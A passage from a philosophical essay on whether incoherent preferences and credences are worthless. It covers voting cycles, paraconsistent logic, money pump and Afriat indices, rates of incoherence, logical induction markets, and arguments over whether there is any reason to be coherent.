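| 12, 12 | 53.7 | 105.1 | 105.1 | Ann and Cara |

A majority approves each change, yet all three councillors prefer the original budget to the final one. They would vote unanimously to restore it, completing the cycle. The council is in much the same position as the diner.

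Miller explains why such chains can go anywhere. Political scientists use the term *yolk* for the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Its radius is r. Unless the yolk is a single point, every policy loses to some policy further from the yolk's centre. But every policy also beats any policy more than 2r further out. So to get from X to Y, the chair of a meeting can arrange votes that move the policy outward until it is more than 2r further out than Y, and then propose Y, which wins.

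In terms of the groups above, all the policies form one group. As Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) write in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, cycling "cannot be confined to a small region of the space". McKelvey's theorem thus refuted the economist Gordon Tullock's argument, recounted in Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, that voting cycles would generally stay within small areas and so wouldn't matter much.

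This is a more convincing case of explosion than the apple trader. Grace assumed that her agent's two prices for an apple both applied everywhere, so it is no surprise that the inconsistency spread everywhere. McKelvey's voters are all coherent and need no currency, and the circles spread without any such assumption because of how the voters' preferences combine.

It may also apply to individuals. Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, suggest that a person may choose as if several points of view, each with its own ideal, were taking a vote. Someone who chose this way would have circular preferences for the same reason as the council, and a trader could lead them to any option through a long enough series of trades.

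### How much order survives

Even in McKelvey's setting, some policies are much harder to reach than others. Feld and colleagues show that no single vote can move the policy further from the centre by more than twice the yolk's radius. The councillors' yolk has a radius of about $17.6 million, so reaching a budget $350 million further out would take at least ten votes, and the proposals would have to jump back and forth across the space. But the chair can reach any policy closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes.

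A limit on the size of each change makes outward movement harder still. Feld and colleagues consider a yolk of radius 1 and allow each proposal to differ from the current policy by at most 6. At a distance of 10 from the centre, one vote can move the policy outward by at most about 0.58, and at a distance of 30 by only about 0.2. If the voters know the whole agenda in advance and look ahead, the chair can't move the policy further out from its starting point by more than four times the yolk's radius, however many votes the agenda contains.

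Voting on one issue at a time can stop the circles. The three councillors' middle preference is 50 for schools and 50 for roads, and no change to just one of these figures can beat that budget. A package that changes both, such as 79 for each, can beat it because Ben and Cara prefer it. Banning packages stops the councillors from trading schools against roads, much as the woman with the ring refuses to trade it against money.

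The council also prefers the closer of two policies in a straight vote whenever the other is more than 2r further from the centre, even though a series of votes could lead from the closer policy to the further one. Feld and Grofman make the same point about individuals, whose preferences they call nearly transitive. They compare this to tennis rankings, where nobody expects a cycle in which the top player beats the fiftieth, the fiftieth beats the hundredth, and the hundredth beats the top player.

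In direct votes, the council strongly prefers moderate policies to extreme ones. But chains of votes connect every policy to every other, so following them leaves no ranking. Grace treats the chains as revealing what the agent's values really imply.

### Contradictions that don't imply everything

Grace's comparison with logic raises the same issue. Explosion is a rule of classical logic, but logicians have developed many *paraconsistent* logics without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. In Bohr's theory, electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also includes Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists used the theory anyway, and did not infer every possible claim about electrons from it.

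One simple paraconsistent logic allows a statement to be true, false or both. Suppose "the shop is open" is both, while "the moon is a loaf of bread" is only false. Then "the shop is open or the moon is a loaf of bread" is true, because its first half is true, and "the shop is not open" is also true. The classical proof's step from these two statements to "the moon is a loaf of bread" fails here, because it depends on the shop not being both open and not open.

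Blocking the step means losing some useful inferences. In this logic, inferring Q from P and "if P then Q" is no longer always valid, at least when the conditional has its simplest form. Similarly, agents that never drew conclusions from chains of preferences couldn't use their preference for the bicycle over the book, and the book over the apple, to conclude anything about the bicycle and the apple.

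Other systems block fewer inferences. One approach, called chunk and permeate, divides an inconsistent theory into consistent parts and lets only some information pass between them. Adaptive logics, pioneered by the logician Diderik Batens, treat statements as consistent until a contradiction turns up, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on that assumption. This seems a sensible policy for preferences too. The raffle winner could trust the chain from the bicycle to the apple, but stop drawing conclusions from chains among the fruits once she noticed that her preferences among them were circular.

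An inconsistency can still be harmful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes inconsistency as a feature of a theory that may be worth repairing, and distinguishes it from absurdity. Limiting a contradiction's effects is also useful while it remains undiscovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large databases often hold conflicting information, and that no general procedure is guaranteed to find all of it. An agent with thousands of preferences has a similar problem.

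### What follows from beliefs and what to infer from them

In *Logic and Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) rejects a different step by distinguishing implication, a relation between statements, from inference, a change in what somebody believes. A person who believes P and "if P then Q" may find Q absurd, and should then perhaps give up one of the two beliefs instead of accepting Q. Even if Q is reasonable, there may be no point in adding it, since a mind that stored every consequence of its beliefs would have no room for anything else.

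Harman also thinks people can reasonably live with a contradiction. Someone who discovers one may see no easy way to resolve it and lack the time to work out the best response. Harman says they should then, at least sometimes, accept that it is there and try to keep it fairly isolated. In his view, people should change their beliefs only for a reason and as little as possible, and removing every inconsistency might mean giving up too much.

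Some philosophers go further and argue that logic must change. They say a contradiction can't imply everything, because ordinary people have inconsistent beliefs but aren't free to believe whatever they please. Steinberger (2016) examines this argument in *Explosion and the normativity of logic* and, as Tajer describes it, objects that a person can always give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. Pinder (2017) defends one version of the argument in *A normative argument against explosion*. Tanaka argues that anyone who adopts a paraconsistent logic should reject Harman's separation of logic from reasoning, so a critic of Grace may have to choose between paraconsistent logic and Harman's separation.

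For preferences, Harman's distinction may be enough. Suppose a trader proves to the apple agent that its own prices imply a dollar is worth nothing. The agent can accept this and stop caring about money, or decide that one of its two prices is wrong. The proof gives no reason to prefer either response, but an agent that follows Harman's advice to change as little as possible will give up a price, because ceasing to care about money would disrupt nearly everything else it wants.

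### What "implicitly" can mean

Grace says that to a slightly incoherent agent, a large class of things are implicitly worth the same. This could mean that a trader can lead the agent from any of these things to any other through trades it accepts. It could also mean that the agent values them equally, whether or not it has noticed. The first claim is true if the conditions for explosion hold, but Grace needs the second to conclude that the agent has no reason to mind which of them it ends up with.

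Harman's account of implicit belief doesn't support the second claim. He says that people implicitly believe whatever their explicit beliefs obviously imply, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. Someone who has never thought about this sum will agree to it at once. By contrast, an agent told that its four apples are worth a million dollars will probably disagree, and showing where the figure comes from takes almost two million trades. In *Change in View*, Harman likewise says only that people can have a reason to believe something because their beliefs immediately imply it.

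Long chains are also unreliable evidence of value. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single extra lump of sugar still cares how much sugar is in the coffee. Similarly, a chain of a thousand trades could hide a large loss if the loss from each trade is too small to notice.

McKelvey drew a similar lesson about voting. He considered ranking policy X at least as good as policy Y whenever a chain of majority votes leads from Y to X. Nearly every policy would then tie with nearly every other, so he concluded that this method seems useless for making social choices. The three councillors all prefer spending 70 on each service to spending 12, so a tie under this method doesn't show that they are collectively indifferent between those budgets.

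Grace could reply that a direct preference is just one more judgement, and ask why the agent should trust it over a chain of others. The agent has good reason to trust it when the chain is very long or each step is barely noticeable. But the diner's circle has only three steps, each as direct and as strongly felt as the preference for keeping the penny, so Grace's question is still unanswered for those four preferences.

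But the diner can look beyond those four to their other plans, which give them a reason to keep the wish for money if these plans are mostly consistent. If a chain of trades doesn't determine what the diner values, circular preferences about pizza are no reason to doubt that the other plans are mostly consistent.

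## Whether some agents are less incoherent than others

Suppose Nora prices an apple at both $1.00 and $1.02, while Will prices one at both $1 and $2. They are equally incoherent by the explosion argument, because each can trade from any holding to any other. But if someone sells each of them an apple at the higher price and buys it back at the lower one, Nora loses 2 cents and Will loses $1. Nora needs about fifty times as many trades as Will to turn four apples into a million dollars.

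If this difference matters, the identical-incoherence problem fails. Nora could then count narrowing the gap between her prices as progress, even if she never closed it.

Total losses can't measure the difference, since a trader can repeat the round trip until either Nora or Will is ruined. Counting contradictions doesn't help much either, because they have one each. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* mentions indices that count violations of consistency, and one based on the largest consistent subset of an agent's choices. Researchers also count cycles in the preferences of language models. A more useful measure divides the loss by something, such as the amount spent or staked. This is called *normalisation*, and the result depends on what we divide by.

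### Two measures for shoppers

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, economists infer that the shopper prefers the first. The shopper's choices are inconsistent if these inferred preferences form a cycle.

Anita spends $10 on food each week. In week 1 apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. In week 2 apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

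The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring how much waste we must tolerate before such a circle disappears. His efficiency index uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts basket k as at least as good as basket l only if

e × (cost of k at the prices when the shopper bought it) ≥ (cost of l at those same prices)

The index is the highest value of e, up to 1, at which no circles remain. Anita's is 0.8, because at that level her $10 basket counts for only $8 and no longer beats the alternative. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

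Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead imagine a trader who buys each basket in the week when it is cheap and sells it to the shopper in the week when she wants it. The trader makes $2 on each of Anita's baskets. The money pump index divides this profit by what the shopper spent:

MPI = (sum, around the circle, of the cost of each basket minus the cost of the next one at the same prices) ÷ (total spending)

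For Anita this is ($2 + $2) ÷ $20, or 20 per cent, the same as the waste in Afriat's index. But the two measures can give different results. In week 1, Bella shops exactly as Anita does. In week 2, apples cost her 50 cents and loaves $1.80, and she buys 2 apples and 5 loaves.

| | Anita | Bella |
|---|---|---|
| Spending each week | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of her week 2 basket at week 1 prices | $8 | $9 |
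| Cost of her week 1 basket at week 2 prices | $8 | $5.60 |
| Afriat's index | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Money pump index | 20% | 27% |

Bella is closer to consistency by Afriat's index and further from it by the money pump index. Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link in her circle, the $1 she could have saved in week 1. The money pump index also includes the $4.40 she could have saved in week 2. In an extreme example from Echenique and colleagues, two of the three links in a circle of purchases are exact ties. Afriat's index is then 1, as it is for a consistent shopper, but the money pump index can be as close to 100 per cent as we like.

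Afriat's index measures roughly how small a change would remove the cycle, and the money pump index measures how much a trader could take before that change is made. Bella could lose more than Anita, but a smaller change would stop her losses.

### What the shopping data showed

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households were inconsistent at some point. But the average index was only about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 on a typical monthly bill of $213. Few households had a median index above 10 per cent. The correlation between the two indices was lower for longer circles, falling from 0.78 for circles of two purchases to 0.52 for circles of four.

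The trader who takes this $12.80 in the index is fictional, and the economists take no position on whether real traders exploit inconsistent shoppers. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the data, which recorded shelf prices even though some shoppers paid less by using coupons. When the economists allowed for pricing errors as large as the typical coupon, they could not rule out that every household was consistent. Their test was cautious by design, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before it rejected consistency for even about 5 per cent of the violations.

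The test also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household at each purchase. The choice of assumptions can affect who counts as incoherent. For example, *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a different notion of maximising utility.

Simulated households that divided their spending at random did better than the real ones on a simple count, with only three or four in 494 inconsistent. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random behaviour is a poor benchmark, since it can look very much like rational behaviour. It would be odd to infer from the comparison that the real shoppers didn't care what they ate.

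An agent may be unable to calculate its own index. The 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, so the economists checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the average and median indices are computationally hard to calculate, which makes them impractical for large datasets.

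### The rate of guaranteed loss

For degrees of belief, a natural measure is how much an agent is certain to lose on bets at its own odds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, define

rate of incoherence = the largest possible value of (guaranteed loss ÷ size of the bets)

where the trader chooses the bets. They consider three ways to size a single bet: its stake, the most the agent could lose on it, and the most the trader could lose on it. To size a set of bets, they either add up the individual sizes or take the largest. This gives six measures.

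Suppose Ravi has credence 0.4 that a coin will land heads and 0.4 that it will land tails. Olga gives each of the ten horses in a race a credence of 0.07, though one must win. Ravi and Olga each sell a trader a $1 bet on every outcome.

| | Ravi | Olga |
|---|---|---|
| Bets sold | 2 at 40 cents | 10 at 7 cents |
| Money collected | 80 cents | 70 cents |
| Money paid out | $1 | $1 |
| Guaranteed loss | 20 cents | 30 cents |
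| Loss as a share of all stakes added together | 10% | 3% |
| Loss as a share of the largest stake | 20% | 30% |

Ravi is more incoherent if we add up the stakes, and Olga is more incoherent if we use only the largest stake. Neither answer is a mistake. Ravi will lose more at a betting shop that caps the total stake at $1, and Olga will lose more at one that caps each bet at $1 but allows any number of bets.

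Some normalisations give the same score to people who lose very different amounts. Suppose a voucher always pays exactly $1, and Nora will buy it for $1.02 and Will for $2. If we divide each person's guaranteed loss by the most they could lose, both score 100 per cent, because the loss is certain and always the same size. If we divide by the number of vouchers, Nora scores 2 cents and Will $1. Schervish and colleagues regard the second result as more intuitive, but they have found no practical interpretation of that normalisation. The others correspond to money that one side would set aside to cover its bets.

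The choice also affects whether a partial repair counts as progress. Schervish and colleagues describe a bettor who will pay 10, 80 and 70 cents for $1 bets on three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If we divide the guaranteed loss by the sum of the stakes, the worst set of bets for this bettor contains only the last two. They cost $1.50 and pay at most $1, so the bettor loses at least 50 cents on $2 of stakes, or 25 per cent. Lowering the first price from 10 cents to nothing doesn't change that rate. If we divide by the largest stake instead, the worst set contains all three bets, and the same repair lowers the rate from 60 to 50 per cent.

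Schervish and colleagues also apply their measure to statisticians who always test a hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, however precise their data. In one example, this habit makes sense only if the hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.76 for one set of data and 0.67 for another. The statistician therefore has two prices for the same bet, as Nora has for an apple. A trader could be sure of taking up to 8.3 per cent of the money the statistician must set aside to cover the bets.

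### Whether less incoherence is better

A lower score is useful to an agent only if it brings something the agent wants. For beliefs, that might be accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) and adding up the results, so a lower Brier score means greater accuracy.

In an example Konek discusses in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Joshua has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. However the coin lands, his Brier score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The score falls to 0.668 if he raises both credences to 0.21, and to 0.5 if he raises them to 0.5. Raising them to 0.5 also reduces his guaranteed loss on a pair of $1 bets from 60 cents to nothing.

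In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved a general version of the result about accuracy. If an agent moves its credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, they become less incoherent and are certain to become more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. The measure of inaccuracy must meet some conditions:

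- It changes smoothly, without jumps, as the credences change.
- It scores each credence separately and adds up the scores.
- Any agent with coherent credences expects its own to score best.
- The average of two credences never scores worse than the average of their scores.

"Nearest" also has to mean nearest by a distance derived from the same measure. The Brier score meets all these conditions.

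De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe a similar link between incoherence and betting losses. If no stake is larger than $1, the most a trader can be sure of winning from an agent, in dollars, equals the smallest total change that would make the agent's credences coherent. Joshua has to add a total of 0.6 to his credences, so his guaranteed loss is 60 cents.

These results guarantee greater accuracy only for certain ways of becoming more coherent, so a less incoherent agent isn't always more accurate. If Joshua moved to 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, he would be perfectly coherent, but if the coin landed tails his Brier score would be 1.62, much worse than before.

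Konek argues that even a guaranteed improvement can be the wrong one to make. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin has only a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, and has to choose between two bets. F pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while G costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With credence 0.2 in heads, he picks G, which has the better expected payoff, 4.6 against 3.8. If he changes his credences in heads and tails to 0.5 each, he becomes immune to Dutch books but picks F, the worse bet. He should instead keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

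Konek points out that conspiracy theorists and excellent forecasters can both be perfectly coherent, but the forecasters' credences are better guides to action. He proposes measuring the practical value of credences by how well they guide choices. He shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path towards coherence improves both accuracy and practical value. So Joshua has something to gain from becoming more coherent, but how much he gains depends on which credences he changes.

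### When new evidence changes the ranking

Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* objects that comparisons between incoherent agents can depend on luck. Two agents, A and B, are unsure of a coin's chance of landing tails, θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each spreads credence over the possible values, and a coherent agent's credences would total 1. A's credence at each value is 1/(1 − θ), which adds up to infinity. B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which adds up to π, so B is less incoherent than A.

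They toss the coin once and update by Bayes' rule, multiplying their credences by θ if it lands tails and by 1 − θ if it lands heads, without rescaling them to sum to 1.

| | A's total credence | B's total credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

If the coin lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B. Neither agent has become less coherent, but which one counts as more rational now depends on the toss. Babic thinks this verdict shouldn't depend on something neither agent controls, since both responded to the evidence in the same way.

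The weak point is updating without rescaling. Babic defends it by arguing that rescaling would remove the incoherence that the measure is meant to assess. But De Bona and Staffel show that even a coherent agent can lose money by skipping this step. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that it will rain and the train will be late, 0.4 that it will rain and the train will be on time, and 0.2 that it won't rain. If it rains, the agent should raise its credence in a late train to 0.5. If it plans to leave the credence at 0.4, a trader who knows the plan can arrange bets that cost the agent 8 cents whether or not it rains.

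De Bona and Staffel recommend that incoherent agents choose plans for updating that add as little as possible to their guaranteed loss. Suppose Jane and Clara both have the two credences of 0.4 above, but credence 0.9 in rain, so their credences don't add up. If it rains, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in a late train and 0.5 in a punctual one, while Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both will then be coherent about the train, but only Jane's plan preserves her earlier view that the two were equally likely. If a contradiction supported every conclusion equally, her old credences could not be a useful guide, yet they are.

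Babic objects to using accuracy to rank incoherent agents, but he finds the argument from guaranteed losses compelling. His example also compares two people, whereas someone deciding whether to repair an inconsistency compares their own present beliefs with the ones they could adopt.

### Prices that improve without becoming consistent

The laws of probability require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, so anyone who is unsure of a difficult theorem is incoherent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using rates of incoherence as a guide for people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. They take up the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty in a way that lets people learn just by thinking or calculating.

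Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a detailed answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that sets a price every day for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price acts as a credence. A separate program slowly proves theorems. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares, and the market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader that runs efficiently can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, judged by what the theorem-proving program has proved so far.

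"Logical Induction" constructs a method of pricing that satisfies the criterion. Each day the method calculates what a growing list of traders would do and searches for prices at which the traders together could make almost no money. It is far too slow for practical use, but a computer could carry it out in principle.

Every day some of the prices are inconsistent, if only because the method hasn't reached most theorems yet. Suppose that today the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 80 cents. A trader who buys both makes 20 cents. If tomorrow's opportunity is worth 10 cents, the next day's 5 cents, and so on, the trader can profit every day forever and never make more than 40 cents in total. If a trader could make 20 cents every day, the prices would violate the criterion. So the inconsistencies that an efficient trader can find must shrink, and in the limit the prices become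 coherent. Will loses another dollar on every round trip because his prices never change.

Garrabrant and colleagues' market is never fully consistent, but its prices are still informative as they improve. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that one inconsistency must make all of an agent's judgements worthless. The prices improve because the method was designed to limit losses, not because the market has a preference against losing money. The method therefore shows that gradual repair is possible, but not that an incoherent agent would want it.

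### Whether the agent accepts the measure

The measures all depend on money or accuracy. Grace could ask why Nora should care about 2 cents when Nora's own prices imply that 2 cents are worth nothing.

The ranking stays the same whatever unit we use to measure the losses. Will loses half the apples he sells in a round trip. If Nora sells 102 apples at $1.00 each, she can buy back 100 at $1.02, so she loses about 2 per cent. The percentages would be the same if we measured the losses in train tickets or anything else they buy at a steady price.

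We can also compare Nora and Will without assuming that a loss is bad. At $1.50, an apple is a bargain by one of Will's prices and too expensive by the other. It is too expensive by both of Nora's. Her prices conflict only between $1.00 and $1.02, so she deals almost exactly like someone who values an apple at $1.01. This difference between Nora and Will is enough to answer the identical-incoherence problem.

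It doesn't give Nora a reason to close the gap. Under these measures, Grace's puzzle about motive remains, but the question becomes "why lose less?" instead of "why be coherent?"

But many incoherent agents do want what the measures count. Joshua can want accurate credences, and the diner wants money for other plans. For such agents, the measures show how much they would gain by becoming less incoherent. If Nora wants to keep her money, raising her lower price to $1.01 saves her a cent on every round trip, even if she never settles on a single price.

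## Whether there is any reason to be coherent as such

Nora had a reason to narrow the gap between her prices because she wanted to keep her money. Suppose Hanna's preferences are as circular as the diner's but will never cause her any loss. She prefers a week in Crete to a week in Lisbon, Lisbon to Norway, and Norway to Crete. The three trips cost the same, she never pays to change a booking, and nobody will ever try to profit from her. If she still has a reason to change her preferences, it must be that they are circular.

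### Choices that depend on the order of the offers

Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He objected that if people's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. He mentioned the sure loss from a Dutch book only in the next sentence.

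Hanna's case is absurd even though she loses nothing. Suppose a friend books her holiday by asking her to choose between two of the trips, and then between the one she chose and the third.

| First question | Her answer | Second question | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crete or Lisbon? | Crete | Crete or Norway? | Norway |
| Lisbon or Norway? | Lisbon | Lisbon or Crete? | Crete |
| Norway or Crete? | Norway | Norway or Lisbon? | Lisbon |

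She always goes wherever the friend mentions last. With any ranking of the three, she would go to the same place in every row.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought the real point of Dutch book arguments was about consistency. In 1980 he described the laws of probability as conditions for evaluating bets consistently, however the bets are described. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, builds on Skyrms and calls the incoherent agent's fault "divided-mind inconsistency", meaning that the agent gives the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at once. A cunning bettor can then sell the agent something at the higher price and buy it back at the lower. Armendt treats the bettor as a dramatic device that makes the fault vivid, so objections that no such bettor exists, or that the agent could refuse to bet, don't address the fault itself.

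This reading avoids Grace's objection that the diner's lost penny amounts to three improvements, because it doesn't depend on the loss being bad. Her apple trader puts two prices on the same apple even if it never trades and doesn't mind losing dollars.

Hanna is a harder case because she hasn't put two prices on anything. A critic can accuse her of ranking Crete both above and below Norway only by assuming transitivity, that is, by treating her preferences for Crete over Lisbon and for Lisbon over Norway as a preference for Crete over Norway. The table is better evidence, since all three trips are available in every row, but it depends on the assumption that she answers the first question without thinking about the second.

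Armendt says that the norm against a divided mind is independent of the advice to pursue one's goals, and he finds it hard to think of a more basic principle that would support it. He also allows that rich rewards for being inconsistent could override the norm, and that a person with a divided mind needn't be confused or blameworthy. So he can tell Hanna what is wrong with her preferences, but he has no further reason to give her if she asks why she should spend an evening fixing them.

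### Whether the flaw is in the beliefs or the preferences

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), David Christensen argues that this account misidentifies the mistake. He considers people who are more confident of one statement than of that statement or another, as if rain were likelier than rain or snow. According to Skyrms and Armendt, their mistake is ultimately in how they value bets. Christensen imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences, and so value no bets. If these agents thought rain likelier than rain or snow, they would still be making a mistake about the weather.

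He proposes instead that a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even if the believer would never bet. If one set of beliefs sanctions odds that together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs themselves.

The philosopher Patrick Maher objected in 1997 that arguments of this kind beg the question against people who reject the laws of probability. A related point by Brian Hedden, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how this can happen. Take an agent with credence 0.4 in X and 0.4 in not-X. Selling a $1 bet on X for 40 cents has the same results as buying a $1 bet on not-X for 60 cents. So if 40 cents is a fair price for both buying and selling the bet on X, the fair price for the bet on not-X is 60 cents, not 40. Someone who thinks 0.4 and 0.4 are sensible credences, perhaps because there is little evidence either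 way, will deny that credences fix fair prices in this way.

Maher also criticised a similar argument by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach for failing to explain "fair" without appealing to preferences. In 2004 Christensen limited his own argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. According to an objection in the encyclopedia, the fault then lies in a simple agent's beliefs and preferences together, so it doesn't follow that the same beliefs are defective in everyone.

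Maher's criticism doesn't help Hanna, because the case against her doesn't involve turning beliefs into prices. But Christensen's defence of coherence doesn't carry over to her either. Because beliefs are supposed to fit the world, it makes some sense to call a set of them defective even if it never affects a choice, whereas Hanna's taste in holidays may not have to fit anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the Dutch book argument, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, shows that incoherence is an "evaluative defect". It doubts that rationality requires people to try to remove every such defect, since trying would be hopeless and counterproductive for most people. It also denies that someone who avoids inconsistency by refusing to form an opinion is more rational than someone who considers incomplete evidence and ends up unsure of a logical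 truth. Similarly, Hanna could stop having circular preferences by no longer caring where she goes, but it is hard to see that as an improvement.

### Reasons for each preference and none for the set

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no reason to be coherent as such. When Hanna compares Norway with Crete, the fjords, the August heat and her friend in Oslo all bear on the choice. She learns nothing about Crete from the fact that preferring it would fit her other preferences. She could become coherent by ranking the three places alphabetically without getting any closer to a holiday she would enjoy. Kolodny makes the same point about beliefs. A consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false, so consistency alone doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth.

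There is a partial answer for beliefs. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is sure to have one true belief and one false one. If a false belief is worse than a true one is good, they would do better to believe neither, whatever the weather. This is a reason against holding the contradictory pair but not a reason for holding every consistent set of beliefs, so it is compatible with much of what Kolodny says. A similar argument about Hanna would need a standard by which her circular preferences are sure to do worse than some alternative. The lost penny provided that standard for the diner, but Hanna loses nothing.

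Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. His "Transparency Account" traces the feeling to people's beliefs about their reasons. If Hanna believes that she has more reason to go to Crete but prefers Norway anyway, it will seem to her that she ought to change her preference, because from her point of view the reasons she believes she has are simply the reasons she has. *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* argues that this account fails to explain why rationality appears to bind us. The account also predicts that Hanna will feel no pressure to change her preferences if, as seems quite possible with holidays, she just likes each trip better than the next and has no beliefs about which one she has more reason to take.

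In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome holds that rationality requires coherence, and that someone who breaks a requirement is to that extent irrational, whatever the cause. He also believes that we ought to be rational, but admits that he has no satisfactory argument for it. According to *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?*, Broome once rejected Kolodny's view and later came close to endorsing it. That paper argues that people who take reasons to be basic, and don't try to derive what we ought to do from facts about rationality, should accept that some of our reasons are reasons to be rational.

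Hanna could therefore agree with Broome that her cyclic preferences are irrational and still have no argument for changing them. Gustafsson's book left the diner in much the same position.

### Which preference should go

Suppose Hanna wants to do what rationality requires anyway. Philosophers state the requirement in two ways.

- *Wide scope*: rationality requires Hanna not to have all three preferences at once.
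- *Narrow scope*: if Hanna prefers Crete to Lisbon and Lisbon to Norway, rationality requires her to prefer Crete to Norway.

The wide-scope version forbids a combination of preferences but doesn't specify which of them to change. Hanna can get a ranking by reversing any one of her three preferences, or any two. All six rankings satisfy the requirement, and so does being indifferent among the three trips. Nor does it require her to change as little as possible, which would take a further principle like Harman's.

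The narrow-scope version does tell her what to prefer, but in a circle it applies three times:

1. She prefers Crete to Lisbon and Lisbon to Norway, so she must prefer Crete to Norway.
2. She prefers Lisbon to Norway and Norway to Crete, so she must prefer Lisbon to Crete.
3. She prefers Norway to Crete and Crete to Lisbon, so she must prefer Norway to Lisbon.

If she obeys all three instructions, she will prefer Crete to Norway, Norway to Lisbon and Lisbon to Crete. This is her original circle in reverse, and the rule now requires her to reverse all three preferences again.

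Narrow-scope requirements cause another problem if people have reason to obey them. Suppose a misleading advertisement makes Hanna prefer a week in an airport hotel to a week in Crete. Since she prefers Crete to Lisbon, she would now have a reason to prefer the airport hotel to Lisbon, just because she was deceived. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Broome's wide-scope requirements avoid it, because Hanna can satisfy them by giving up her preference for the hotel.

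Kolodny replies that not all requirements have wide scope. If people believe they have conclusive reason to do something but don't intend to do it, they should form the intention rather than talk themselves out of the belief. If something similar holds for preferences, it sometimes determines which attitude an agent should change. For example, if Hanna judges that Crete would be better for her than Norway, she should drop her preference for Norway and keep the judgement. But if she has made no such judgement, Kolodny's reply doesn't determine which preference she should change.

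Knowing which preference to change matters more when there are several circles. Suppose Hanna also considers Scotland, which she likes less than Norway but more than Crete or Lisbon. She now has a second circle, since she prefers Lisbon to Norway, Norway to Scotland and Scotland to Lisbon. If she comes to prefer Norway to Lisbon, both circles disappear, leaving the ranking Norway, Scotland, Crete, Lisbon. If she instead comes to prefer Crete to Norway, she breaks the original circle but creates a new one out of Crete, Norway and Scotland, so she still has two.

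Even if a repair did take her from two circles to one, it wouldn't count as progress by the requirement to be coherent, because she would still be breaking it. We could give her a separate requirement for each set of three trips and count how many she breaks, but we would then have to explain why the count matters. In *Illusions of Degree*, Pethick (2025) challenges the common view that coherence comes in degrees. If he is right, the measures based on betting losses track something other than coherence, though it does come in degrees.

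Removing a circle may also not make someone coherent. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue that a random collection of unrelated attitudes isn't incoherent, but isn't coherent either, because the attitudes don't support one another. If Hanna stopped having any preferences about holidays, she would satisfy the wide-scope requirement but still not be coherent in their sense.

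### The circle as a sign of some other mistake

Benjamin Kiesewetter shares Kolodny's doubts about structural requirements, which concern how attitudes fit together. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality* in the journal *Mind*, he finds it unclear what a rational requirement could be if we need not have any reason to comply with it. He also rejects the reply that people who break these requirements are failing to follow reasons they think they have.

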